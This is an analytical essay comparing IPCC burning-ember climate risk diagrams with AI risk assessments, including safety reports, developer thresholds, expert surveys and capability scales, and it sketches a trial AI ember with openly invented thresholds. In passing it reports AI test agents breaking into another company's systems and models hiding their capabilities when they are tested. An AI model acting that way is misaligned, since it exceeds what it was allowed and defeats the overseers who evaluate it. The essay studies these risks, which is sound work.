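The index gives undetectable risk 0 points, moderate 1, high 2 and very high 3. A point inside a transition gets a value in between, so 1.5 means halfway from moderate to high. A 2015 document of the UN climate convention had already scored the Reasons for Concern this way. Magnan, Pörtner, Duvat and their co-authors did the same in *Estimating the global risk of anthropogenic climate change* (2021), using the embers from the three special reports of 2018 and 2019. They found that by the end of the century the combined score would be twice today's with low emissions and four times today's with very high emissions.

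A small example shows what the arithmetic does. The five risks in this table are invented:

| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Mean** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| **Median** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The mean is the total divided by five, and the median is the middle value when the five are put in order. Between 1.5 and 2 °C the median rises by a whole level because B and C turn high. The mean rises by only 0.6 because D and E do not change. The real embers behave in much the same way over this range, with their mean rising by roughly one level per degree and their median almost twice as fast.

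The example also shows how the scale saturates. Risk A reaches 3 at 2 °C and stays there, however much worse the harm becomes. Above 3 °C the mean rises only because D and E are still rising, and the median cannot rise. In the real data, the most severe tenth of the embers are already at the top of the scale at 2 to 2.5 °C. Marbaix and colleagues point out that some harms do stop increasing there, such as the loss of a species. But heat deaths can keep rising, and the index treats both cases alike.

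The most questionable choice is giving a high risk exactly twice the value of a moderate one. The written definitions do not support this, because moderate risk depends mainly on detection and attribution, and high risk on severity. If each level above moderate were instead three times as bad as the one below, the scores would be 0, 1, 3 and 9, and the mean of the five risks at 2 °C would be 3.2, slightly above "high". With equal steps, the mean is only a little over halfway from moderate to high.

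The median is high on both scales because it depends only on the order of the levels. That is a good reason to prefer it, and Marbaix and colleagues mostly do. However, the median does not reflect how severe the worst risks are. It would be the same if A were only high at 2 °C instead of very high.

A claim that risk will quadruple depends even more on the scale. If half of all risks were undetectable today and half moderate, the mean score would be 0.5. If all later became high, it would be 2, four times as much. With the scores 0, 1, 3 and 9, the same change would be sixfold. Magnan and colleagues' result therefore shows that risk grows much more with very high emissions than with low ones, but the multiples mean little.

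Lempert (2021), in *Measuring Global Climate Risk*, suggested that the index might help track progress on climate change. It could do this within one set of embers, for example by showing how the score changes as the world warms or as emission forecasts fall. Comparing scores between reports would be misleading, because a new panel with a lower threshold for "high" risk would raise the score even if nothing in the world had changed.

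### The results for 121 embers

Marbaix and colleagues split the embers into a regional group, covering continents and polar regions, and a global group, covering systems such as oceans and food supply. They left out the Reasons for Concern and all embers that assume strong adaptation.

The median risk rises from moderate to high between 1.5 and 2 °C in the regional group and between 1.5 and 2.3 °C in the global group. In the regional group, it then rises from high to very high between 2.5 and about 3.2 °C. At 1.5 °C, about a third of all embers are at least halfway from moderate to high, and slightly under a tenth are at least halfway from high to very high. More than half reach moderate risk at about 1 °C, and warming had already reached about 1.2 °C in 2014–2023.

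At 3 °C the regional risks are about half a level higher than the global ones. Double counting may explain part of the gap. If heat is a high risk in four regions, it counts four times in the regional group but only once in the global group, where milder conditions elsewhere may also lower its grade. To test whether chapters with many embers had distorted the results, the team gave every chapter the same total weight, which hardly changed them.

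That test cannot correct for the embers that nobody drew. About half of the regional chapters have none, and most of the other teams drew embers only for key risks, which they had chosen because they could become severe. The article's finding that half of the risks are high at around 2 °C therefore applies to a list selected mostly for severity. The ocean embers are an exception, since they include systems that may never be in serious danger, and all the global risks that are still low at 3 °C concern oceans or coasts. The median would be lower if other chapter teams had also drawn embers for minor risks, though it might be higher if the missing regions had embers.

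The set of embers also shrinks as the temperature rises. Embers from the 2018 report stop at 2.5 °C, so the averages at 2 °C and 3 °C describe partly different risks. Marbaix and colleagues attribute small jumps in the global mean to this change in the set.

They also note that the UN climate convention's 2015 document had reported the same increase of about one level per degree in the 2014 embers, and suggest that some key conclusions remain valid as knowledge advances. Part of this stability probably comes from the format. A typical ember passes through three transitions over roughly 3 °C, so it rises by about one level per degree wherever its thresholds lie. The thresholds moved a good deal between 2014 and 2022.

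### Strong adaptation

For human systems, strong adaptation lowers the median risk at 2 °C from high to moderate, and delays the start of the transition to high risk by about 0.5 °C and the end by about 1 °C. Using only the special reports, Magnan and colleagues had estimated that adaptation could cut the global risk score by about half. Even then, by 2100 the risk would be a third higher than today's with low emissions and double today's with very high emissions.

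These gains are uncertain because IPCC authors assessed only 29 risks at two or more levels of adaptation, and none of these risks concerns ecosystems. The group with strong adaptation also contains fewer risks than the group without it, so some of the difference may come from which risks the authors chose to assess. About half of the strong-adaptation embers stop at 2 or 3 °C because the scenarios behind them include no further warming.

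Comparing the same risk with and without strong adaptation avoids the problem of different groups. Marbaix and colleagues also plot these pairs, and strong adaptation appears to reduce risk substantially up to about 2.5 °C of warming. Assessing several levels of adaptation can also reveal worse outcomes. For heat-related illness and death between 1.5 and 2.5 °C of warming, the 2018 report gave risks from just above moderate to high, assuming only adjustments people make by themselves. The 2022 report considered three levels of adaptation and gave risks from moderate to very high.

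### Confidence in the transitions

IPCC authors had high or very high confidence in about 40% of the transitions, medium confidence in somewhat under half, and low confidence in about 15%. Almost all the very high ratings are for the transition from undetectable to moderate risk, where authors can point to events that have already happened. Most of the low ratings are for the transition to very high risk. There are fewer studies of strong warming, perhaps partly because researchers have concentrated on 1.5 and 2 °C since the Paris Agreement.

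The averages give a transition placed with low confidence the same weight as one placed with near certainty, so the results for 3 °C and above are less certain than the smooth curves make them look.

### Do the Reasons for Concern confirm the averages?

Marbaix and colleagues compared their results with the two Reasons for Concern whose aims are most similar, RFC3 (distribution of impacts) and RFC4 (global aggregate impacts). The midpoint of the transition to high risk is 1.75 °C for both the regional embers and RFC3, about 1.9 °C for the global embers, and 2.0 °C for RFC4. They acknowledge that some of this match may be due to chance, but conclude that a "partly independent analysis" tends to confirm the two Reasons for Concern.

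"Partly" is generous here. The 2022 panels worked from summaries of the other chapters, and the evidence cited for RFC3 includes the same embers that make up most of the regional group. Both sides also use the same definitions and much the same research, so they would still agree if that research contained an error.

Alexandre Magnan is an author of both the database article and the chapter by O'Neill and colleagues that set the 2022 bars. This overlap matters less because the averages are calculated mechanically from published numbers and anyone can rerun the code.

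The comparison is still a useful check on consistency. The RFC4 bar turns red less than a degree from the median ember, and the gap might have been larger if the panel had misread the chapters.

### Proposals for the next assessment

Marbaix and colleagues want the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report to include embers for every region, with separate bars for parts of a region that face different risks. They want experts to record, as they make each judgment, what the ember covers and why each transition lies where it does. They also want teams to reassess risks that already have embers, keeping the same definitions and changing the method only when necessary and with an explanation. So far only the Reasons for Concern have been through several full assessments, so only they show how judgments of the same risk have changed.

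Standard levels of adaptation would be harder to agree on. The article proposes describing them by four features: how far the measures depart from current practice, how widespread they are, whether they keep pace with the growing risk, and whether they overcome existing limits. Two chapter teams could then at least mean similar things by "high adaptation". But experts would still have to judge whether a measure is a major departure from current practice, and the answer would differ between a Dutch port and a farming village in the Sahel.

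The 2025 database paper also suggests more embers for the side effects of climate policy. The only examples so far are in the land report. They grade the risks to food, water and ecosystems against the area of land that energy crops would occupy in 2050. Embers could also cover warming that passes 1.5 °C and later falls back, though a single temperature scale cannot show whether temperatures are rising or falling.

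These reforms would make embers easier to compare and check. They would not add probabilities, and an explanation agreed by the group could still hide disagreement among the experts. Publishing each expert's estimates anonymously would reveal such disagreement, and online forms could collect the estimates with little extra work. The team already has a draft tool for combining experts' answers.

### A report without a timetable

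Nobody knows when these proposals could take effect, because governments have not agreed when to publish the three Working Group volumes of the Seventh Assessment, including the Working Group II volume, where most new embers would normally appear. According to Keating's *Q&A* (2026) on the news site Carbon Brief, the assessment cycle began in July 2023, and governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the Synthesis Report, which follows those volumes, in 2029.

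The dispute is about whether all three volumes should be ready for the next global stocktake, which is due to conclude in 2028. The stocktake reviews progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the volumes in time for it, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want a slower schedule, arguing that it would leave more time for review and let more scientists from developing countries take part.

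In October 2026 the governments met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. The session ran past its last day, and many delegations from small island states and the least developed countries had to leave before the end, as Varadhan reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (2026). Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, gives the four options that were left:

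| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, too early to use new embers under any of the four options. Under three of them, the embers could still reach ministers before the stocktake concludes. A faster schedule could also make it harder to fill the gaps in the regional embers, since difficulties with the elicitation kept one regional diagram out of the last report.

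On 4 December 2026, after a further session online, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, who told *Le Figaro* that the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

### The call for a separate risk assessment

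In *We need a global assessment of avoidable climate change risks*, published in *Nature* on 25 February 2026, Stott, Lo and colleagues (2026) call for an additional kind of climate assessment. Rowan Sutton and Peter Stott of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, led the group. They argue that the IPCC has concentrated on what scientists know with most confidence, whereas a risk assessment should start from the outcomes that societies most want to avoid and then examine how likely they are.

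The embers show how bad the harm would be at each level of warming. Stott and colleagues would instead choose a severe harm, such as five metres of sea-level rise, and estimate how its probability changes over time with high and low emissions. An outcome that now looks like a remote worst case might become likely a century later, and readers could see how much of that risk lower emissions would remove.

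Stott and colleagues write that there has never been an internationally mandated global assessment of climate risks. This is true only if such an assessment must systematically examine how probable the worst outcomes are. Governments commissioned the IPCC's chapters on key risks and approved the summaries, but those chapters do not examine this systematically. Stott and colleagues suggest that the UN Secretary-General could appoint a council to run such an assessment, or that a body such as the World Meteorological Organization could lead it. They want a quick first version on a few of the gravest risks, with updates about every five years.

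Their examples show how much judgment would remain. For London, they used 450,000 simulations to estimate the chance that the sea will exceed the limit of the present Thames Barrier system, but their worst case depends on a poorly understood way in which Antarctic ice cliffs might collapse. For South America, they estimate that by 2100 more than three in four people could face intolerable humid heat in a plausible worst case, compared with fewer than one in 300 today. They chose to define intolerable as a wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) of 29 °C, the middle of a published range of 26 to 31 °C. They say precise probabilities are not yet possible for either example. But a reader who disagrees with 29 °C can recalculate with another threshold, which is much harder with a colour.

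## AI risk assessments that already use levels or structured expert judgment

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no proposal to draw burning embers for artificial intelligence (AI) or to sort its risks into Reasons for Concern. International panels instead describe AI risks in words, AI companies set thresholds for their own models, and researchers have asked hundreds of experts for probabilities. None of these methods has all the features that make the IPCC's colours usable: a shared scale that anyone can measure, a published definition of each level, and assessors who gain nothing from where the levels fall.

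### Two international assessments without levels

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the closest counterpart to an IPCC volume. Governments started the series at a summit in 2023. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many tasks, such as writing text and computer code. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 30 people write it, and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comment on a draft. The writers have full discretion over the text, so governments do not approve it line by line as they do an IPCC summary.

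Bengio and colleagues cover eight risks, from AI-generated scams to loss of control. Their executive summary describes the evidence for each in words, without risk levels or confidence grades. They report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and that people have used it for manipulation, but not yet widely. They find it hard to tell how much practical obstacles still stop people who want biological weapons from getting them.

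The *International AI Safety Report* shows disagreement more openly than an ember does. Under principles the UK government published, its writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. According to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a reposted news article, the 2025 edition described three opinions on loss of control: some experts found it implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Readers don't learn how many experts hold each opinion. An IPCC panel would have had to agree on a colour, which would have told readers even less about the split.

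The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a separate body that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members. They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the launch, one speaker said they had written it in about a month and a half. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

The panel's executive summary also has no risk levels. The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Readers cannot tell whether "may" means 1% or 30%, and a European reviewer made the same complaint about the IPCC's 2006 draft. The panel is more precise about what it doesn't know, naming seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and the danger that AI could help someone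 cause a pandemic.

Agreement between the two assessments is weak evidence that either is right. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for one of its own main arguments, that governments must act before the evidence is complete or risk acting too late.

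The two groups define loss of control differently. For Bengio and colleagues, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September the UN panel responded with a brief on the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI that acts by itself. This definition is easier to meet because it includes cases where people later regain control. Two teams with the same evidence could therefore place the risk at different levels, much as the IPCC's threshold for large-scale singular events depended partly on which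 events its authors counted.

The panel explained the incident by three conditions that came together: a misaligned goal (one that the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model, when it was also a failure of the company's oversight. The panel did say that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it matters for any graded scale. If poor precautions explain much of the risk, a scale based only on what models can do would miss that part, just as an ember based only on the flood would leave out the houses.

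### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies use levels. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies will manage risks as their models become more capable. Typically, a company names a dangerous capability, tests its new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold.

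The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition is more exact than the IPCC's description of red as "severe and widespread". Google DeepMind sets its own "critical capability levels" for each field, and Anthropic ties its levels to sets of safeguards.

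*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese institute that also develops models, sorts recent models into green, yellow and red zones for risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication. Developers may release a green-zone model routinely and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and developers should suspend development or deployment of a red-zone model. The report placed no model in the red zone. It rated most models yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and all of them green for cyberattacks.

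These zones are more like the climate researchers' 1990 traffic light than the burning-ember diagrams. Whoever sets the boundaries between zones also decides how much risk is acceptable, a decision the IPCC's authors tried to leave to governments.

Developers also treat missing evidence in the opposite way to the IPCC. A climate risk stays white until scientists have detected an impact and attributed it to climate change. The Shanghai researchers reported that they could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not confirmed this. This approach is sensible when the harm could be sudden and irreversible. But a level can then rise because the tests are poor, and readers may wrongly assume that the tests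 found a danger.

The tests are a weak point because they have problems that temperature does not. The UN panel notes that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, so the test now barely separates the strongest models. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests. They have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, and may hide what they can do.

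The companies choose the thresholds, design most of the tests and grade their own models. According to the UN panel, no outsider verifies the thresholds, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. A company that judges its own model to be over a threshold has to pay for more safeguards or delay a release. Anthropic's decision shows that a developer may still choose the more cautious judgment, but outsiders have no good way to find the cases where a developer did not.

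*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading AI systems with a method adapted from one that engineers use for nuclear power plants. Assessors trace the paths by which a system could cause harm, place each path in separate bands for likelihood and severity, and write down their evidence and assumptions. The bands are wide, for example a factor of ten. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

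Nuclear engineers can estimate a plant's failure rate from the known failure rates of its pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts this way, and that the model may fail in new ways, so the probability bands also rest on judgment. But an assessor who cannot choose between 2% and 4% may still be able to choose between 1% and 10%, which answers IPCC authors' objection that the uncertainties are too great for probabilities.

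### A severity scale with numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used both written levels and probabilities. It reports a Delphi study of 272 people from 37 countries, held in three anonymous online rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

The experts judged 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Substantial harm could mean 1–99 casualties or a loss of $1–100 million. Severe harm could mean up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments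 carry on as usual, and once assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic):

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
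| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | At least 5% |

If Saeri and colleagues had coloured these five risks by average severity, all of them would have had about the same colour, roughly halfway between substantial and severe. But the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe, so they must have expected more mid-scale harm from false information. A government would probably want to treat the two risks differently. Climate planners have the same problem when two embers are red, but the IPCC publishes no distribution that would show them the difference.

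The main result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if everyone carries on as usual. This result depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counts, which makes each death equivalent to $100,000. A financial crisis in which nobody dies would qualify. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. This left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion.

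An earlier forecasting tournament counted only disasters that kill about 800 million people and produced probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference between those figures and the Delphi study's 10% or more must come from how the organisers defined a catastrophe. Two embers that defined purple differently would be just as hard to compare, and the IPCC gives no numbers that would alert readers to the difference.

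The experts expected pragmatic efforts to lower the average severity of every risk, but by at most about half a level. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% estimated chance of catastrophe. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues described the efforts in a single sentence. They didn't specify a budget for fear of anchoring the answers, and they accept that the experts probably imagined different policies. IPCC teams had the same problem with the term "high adaptation".

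The choice of experts may have pushed the figures up. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than others, and that each expert rated only risks in their own field, where they may be especially concerned. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although specialists had ranked it 20th for severity. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America.

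The study's elicitation improves on the IPCC's in some ways. The experts did not have to reach consensus, the final figures come from a calculation, and the data are public. However, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers at the start of every new round. This saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged, so an estimate may have stayed the same partly because keeping it was easier, not only because the expert still believed it.

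### Experts who do not converge

The experts' typical estimates in the Delphi study clustered around substantial harm. The experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was, especially for risks without precedents, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The land report's panel had similar difficulty in the middle of the scale.

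The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how far discussion can close such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both groups spent four months making forecasts, discussing them in teams and trying to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues cite 3% as the forecasters' estimate without mentioning the lower figure, although they warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities than superforecasters.

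Some of the same researchers then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, which Rosenberg and others described in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the two medians were still more than a hundredfold apart.

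These results count against a method that ends in consensus. If the 22 participants had gone through the land panel's three rounds, they would have had to choose a meaninglessly wide range or hide a disagreement that eight weeks of argument had not resolved. Climate panels may converge more easily because they share decades of measurements, and perhaps also because the IPCC recruits them from its own authors, while the tournament's organisers deliberately chose people who would disagree.

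Neither group has yet been shown to be right. Most forecasts about extinction cannot be scored in time to be useful, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two.

### Scale, definitions and independence

| Assessment | What the assessors grade | Measure | Definitions of levels | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC embers | Climate risks | Usually temperature | Published, mostly in words | Scientists, with governments approving the summary |
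| AI safety report and UN panel | Strength of evidence and nature of risks, in words | None shared | No levels in either executive summary | Independent experts |
| Developers' frameworks | Single AI models | Tests for each capability | Published by each company | The developer |
| Shanghai zones | AI models, by risk | Tests for each risk | Published, as instructions | An institute that develops models |
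| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks | Severity by 2030 | Published, partly in numbers | 272 experts |

AI risk assessments lack a shared scale like global temperature, and this is probably the hardest gap to fill. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 2030, so each expert had to guess both how fast AI would advance by then and how much harm it would do. A burning-ember diagram separates the equivalent climate questions because it shows the risk at 2 °C of warming, regardless of when the world reaches it.

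*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a 2025 pilot study by Malcolm Murray and others, used published cybersecurity tasks of varying difficulty. Broadly, experts estimated how likely an attack was to succeed if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task. Estimates for progressively harder tasks describe how risk rises with capability. The study was small, covered one kind of harm and depended on a single set of tasks, which newer models may soon master. But it links a test score to a harm, a step that most company thresholds leave to the judgment of the people who set them.

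However, a shared scale would not remove the disagreement. The UN panel cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters estimated US productivity growth. The economists' median for 2030 was about 1.2% a year, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when the experts assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed mainly on how the economy would respond. The same problem would arise at every point on an AI ember's scale, since experts who agree on what a model can do may still disagree about what people will do with it.

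Definitions are the easiest gap to fill because OpenAI and Saeri et al. have already published numerical ones, which a group could combine or amend within months.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most promising home for a shared assessment in terms of independence, because its members serve in a personal capacity. It is also a standing body that will update its findings. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. But the General Assembly barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, so it could not fully grade the risks from weapons, which Saeri and colleagues' experts placed among the most severe. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel as structurally opaque.

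In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, describes a tension between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. The IPCC settled the same tension by having governments approve its summaries, and in 2007 they used that power to keep the burning-ember diagram out. The UN's AI panel has full discretion over its text, so no delegation could veto a diagram in the same way, but governments would find it easier to ignore a diagram they had never agreed to.

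## A trial burning ember for AI risk

The most direct way to test whether the IPCC's format would work for AI is to draw one bar and see which steps fail. The example bar grades the risk that attackers using AI will cut people off from hospital care, electricity or water. The measurements of real models are genuine, but the three experts, their estimates and the thresholds for each colour are invented, so the result doesn't show how dangerous today's models are.

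### Five concerns

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes risks along several dimensions and traces the pathways that lead to harm. Both approaches help people who want to prevent a particular harm. The Reasons for Concern have a different purpose, which is to let readers with different values find the loss that matters most to them. An AI counterpart would therefore need categories of loss:

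| Reason for Concern | Possible AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| RFC1, unique and threatened systems | Things that are hard to rebuild, such as trust in elections | Poorly |
| RFC2, extreme weather events | Serious incidents, such as large cyberattacks | Partly |
| RFC3, distribution of impacts | Who bears the harm | Well |
| RFC4, global aggregate impacts | Total harm worldwide | Well, with the same difficulties |
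| RFC5, large-scale singular events | An engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control | Well, but with weaker evidence |

The distribution of impacts matters at least as much for AI as for climate. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. AI can still harm people in countries where hardly anyone uses it, because criminals can use it to attack a hospital there.

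A bar for total harm would revive the 2001 argument about using a colour for benefits. People build AI for its benefits, so leaving them out would mislead readers more than it does in a climate bar. Climate scientists can study singular events through ice sheets that shrank in past warm periods, but AI has no comparable past.

The parallel with extreme weather is looser because attackers, unlike storms, look for gaps in defences. RFC1 is the hardest to match because biologists know where the reefs are and roughly how much heat they can tolerate, but nobody has a similar measure for public trust.

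Cyberattacks on essential services belong with the serious incidents. The example covers only this risk because it is hard to choose one colour for two kinds of harm, as the RFC4 bar showed.

### Choosing a scale

Temperature suits the embers because the planet has one average temperature at a time, a degree is the same amount anywhere on the scale, and physics links warming to many of the harms. No measure of AI has all of these properties. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the available scores can rank models roughly but cannot show how much better one is than another. An ember diagram could still work with such scores, since readers mainly need to know that risk rises along the scale, though they would have to ignore the width of each colour band. It would not work if the same score went with little harm in one case and great harm in another.

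**Training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to define. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers rarely publish the figure, and it has become a poorer guide to a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it use more computation while it answers.

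**Benchmark scores** are public and plentiful, but models soon reach the top of any one test, as they have with the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Lewis adds that someone who gets six maths questions right is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which avoids relying on a single test, but the index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150 because it changed the units.

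**Degree of autonomy** is closer to what people fear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described agents that could complete clearly specified research tasks set by a human supervisor, even ones that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided whether to deploy a model. This description is useful, but it gives a stage instead of a number. Autonomy also depends on the user, who may let a model act alone or make it ask before every step, so in the IPCC's terms it is closer to exposure than to hazard.

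**Task length** is the best candidate measure for cyberattacks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, calls its measure the time horizon. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. A model then tries the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the human working time at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. On this curve, a model with horizon h succeeds at a task of t hours with probability 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

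The measure is easy to understand because its unit is the time a person takes to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists cybersecurity among the main kinds of task. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour work week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

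### Weak points of the scale

Long tasks are expensive to write and to test on people. The news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took 16 hours or more, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in their account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

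The tasks are also tidier than real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answer. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. At the present pace, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress.

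Even the 50% success rate is the wrong one to use for an attacker, who may be able to attempt a break-in a hundred times and need only one success. With b set at 1 for illustration, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at 10-hour tasks 80% of the time and at 360-hour tasks 10% of the time, and the 360-hour tasks may be the ones to worry about. But retrying helps less than the formula implies. METR found that an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed at another third.

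Unlike with average temperature, where there is one value for the whole world, we also have to choose which AI model's horizon to plot, since many are in use at once, some open to anyone and others restricted. A very capable model that only a few vetted companies can use may do less harm than a weaker one that criminals can download. The example uses the best model available to the public, which leaves out any that developers are running privately.

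Finally, AI moves up its scale very fast. At 0.2–0.3 °C a decade, the world takes around twenty years to warm by half a degree, while a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. It would grow by 20–30% in the four to six weeks that the IPCC's 2022 panels took for their private judgments and online meetings.

### What the colours mean

The 2014 definitions carry over in outline. To avoid weighing deaths against money, the example counts only the people who lose hospital care, power or water for at least a week in a year because of attacks that needed AI:

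| Level | Invented threshold |
|---|---|
| Undetectable (white) | Nobody has attributed such a loss to AI with at least medium confidence |
| Moderate (yellow) | 100,000 people, attributed with at least medium confidence |
| High (red) | 10 million people |
| Very high (purple) | 500 million people, with repairs taking many months |

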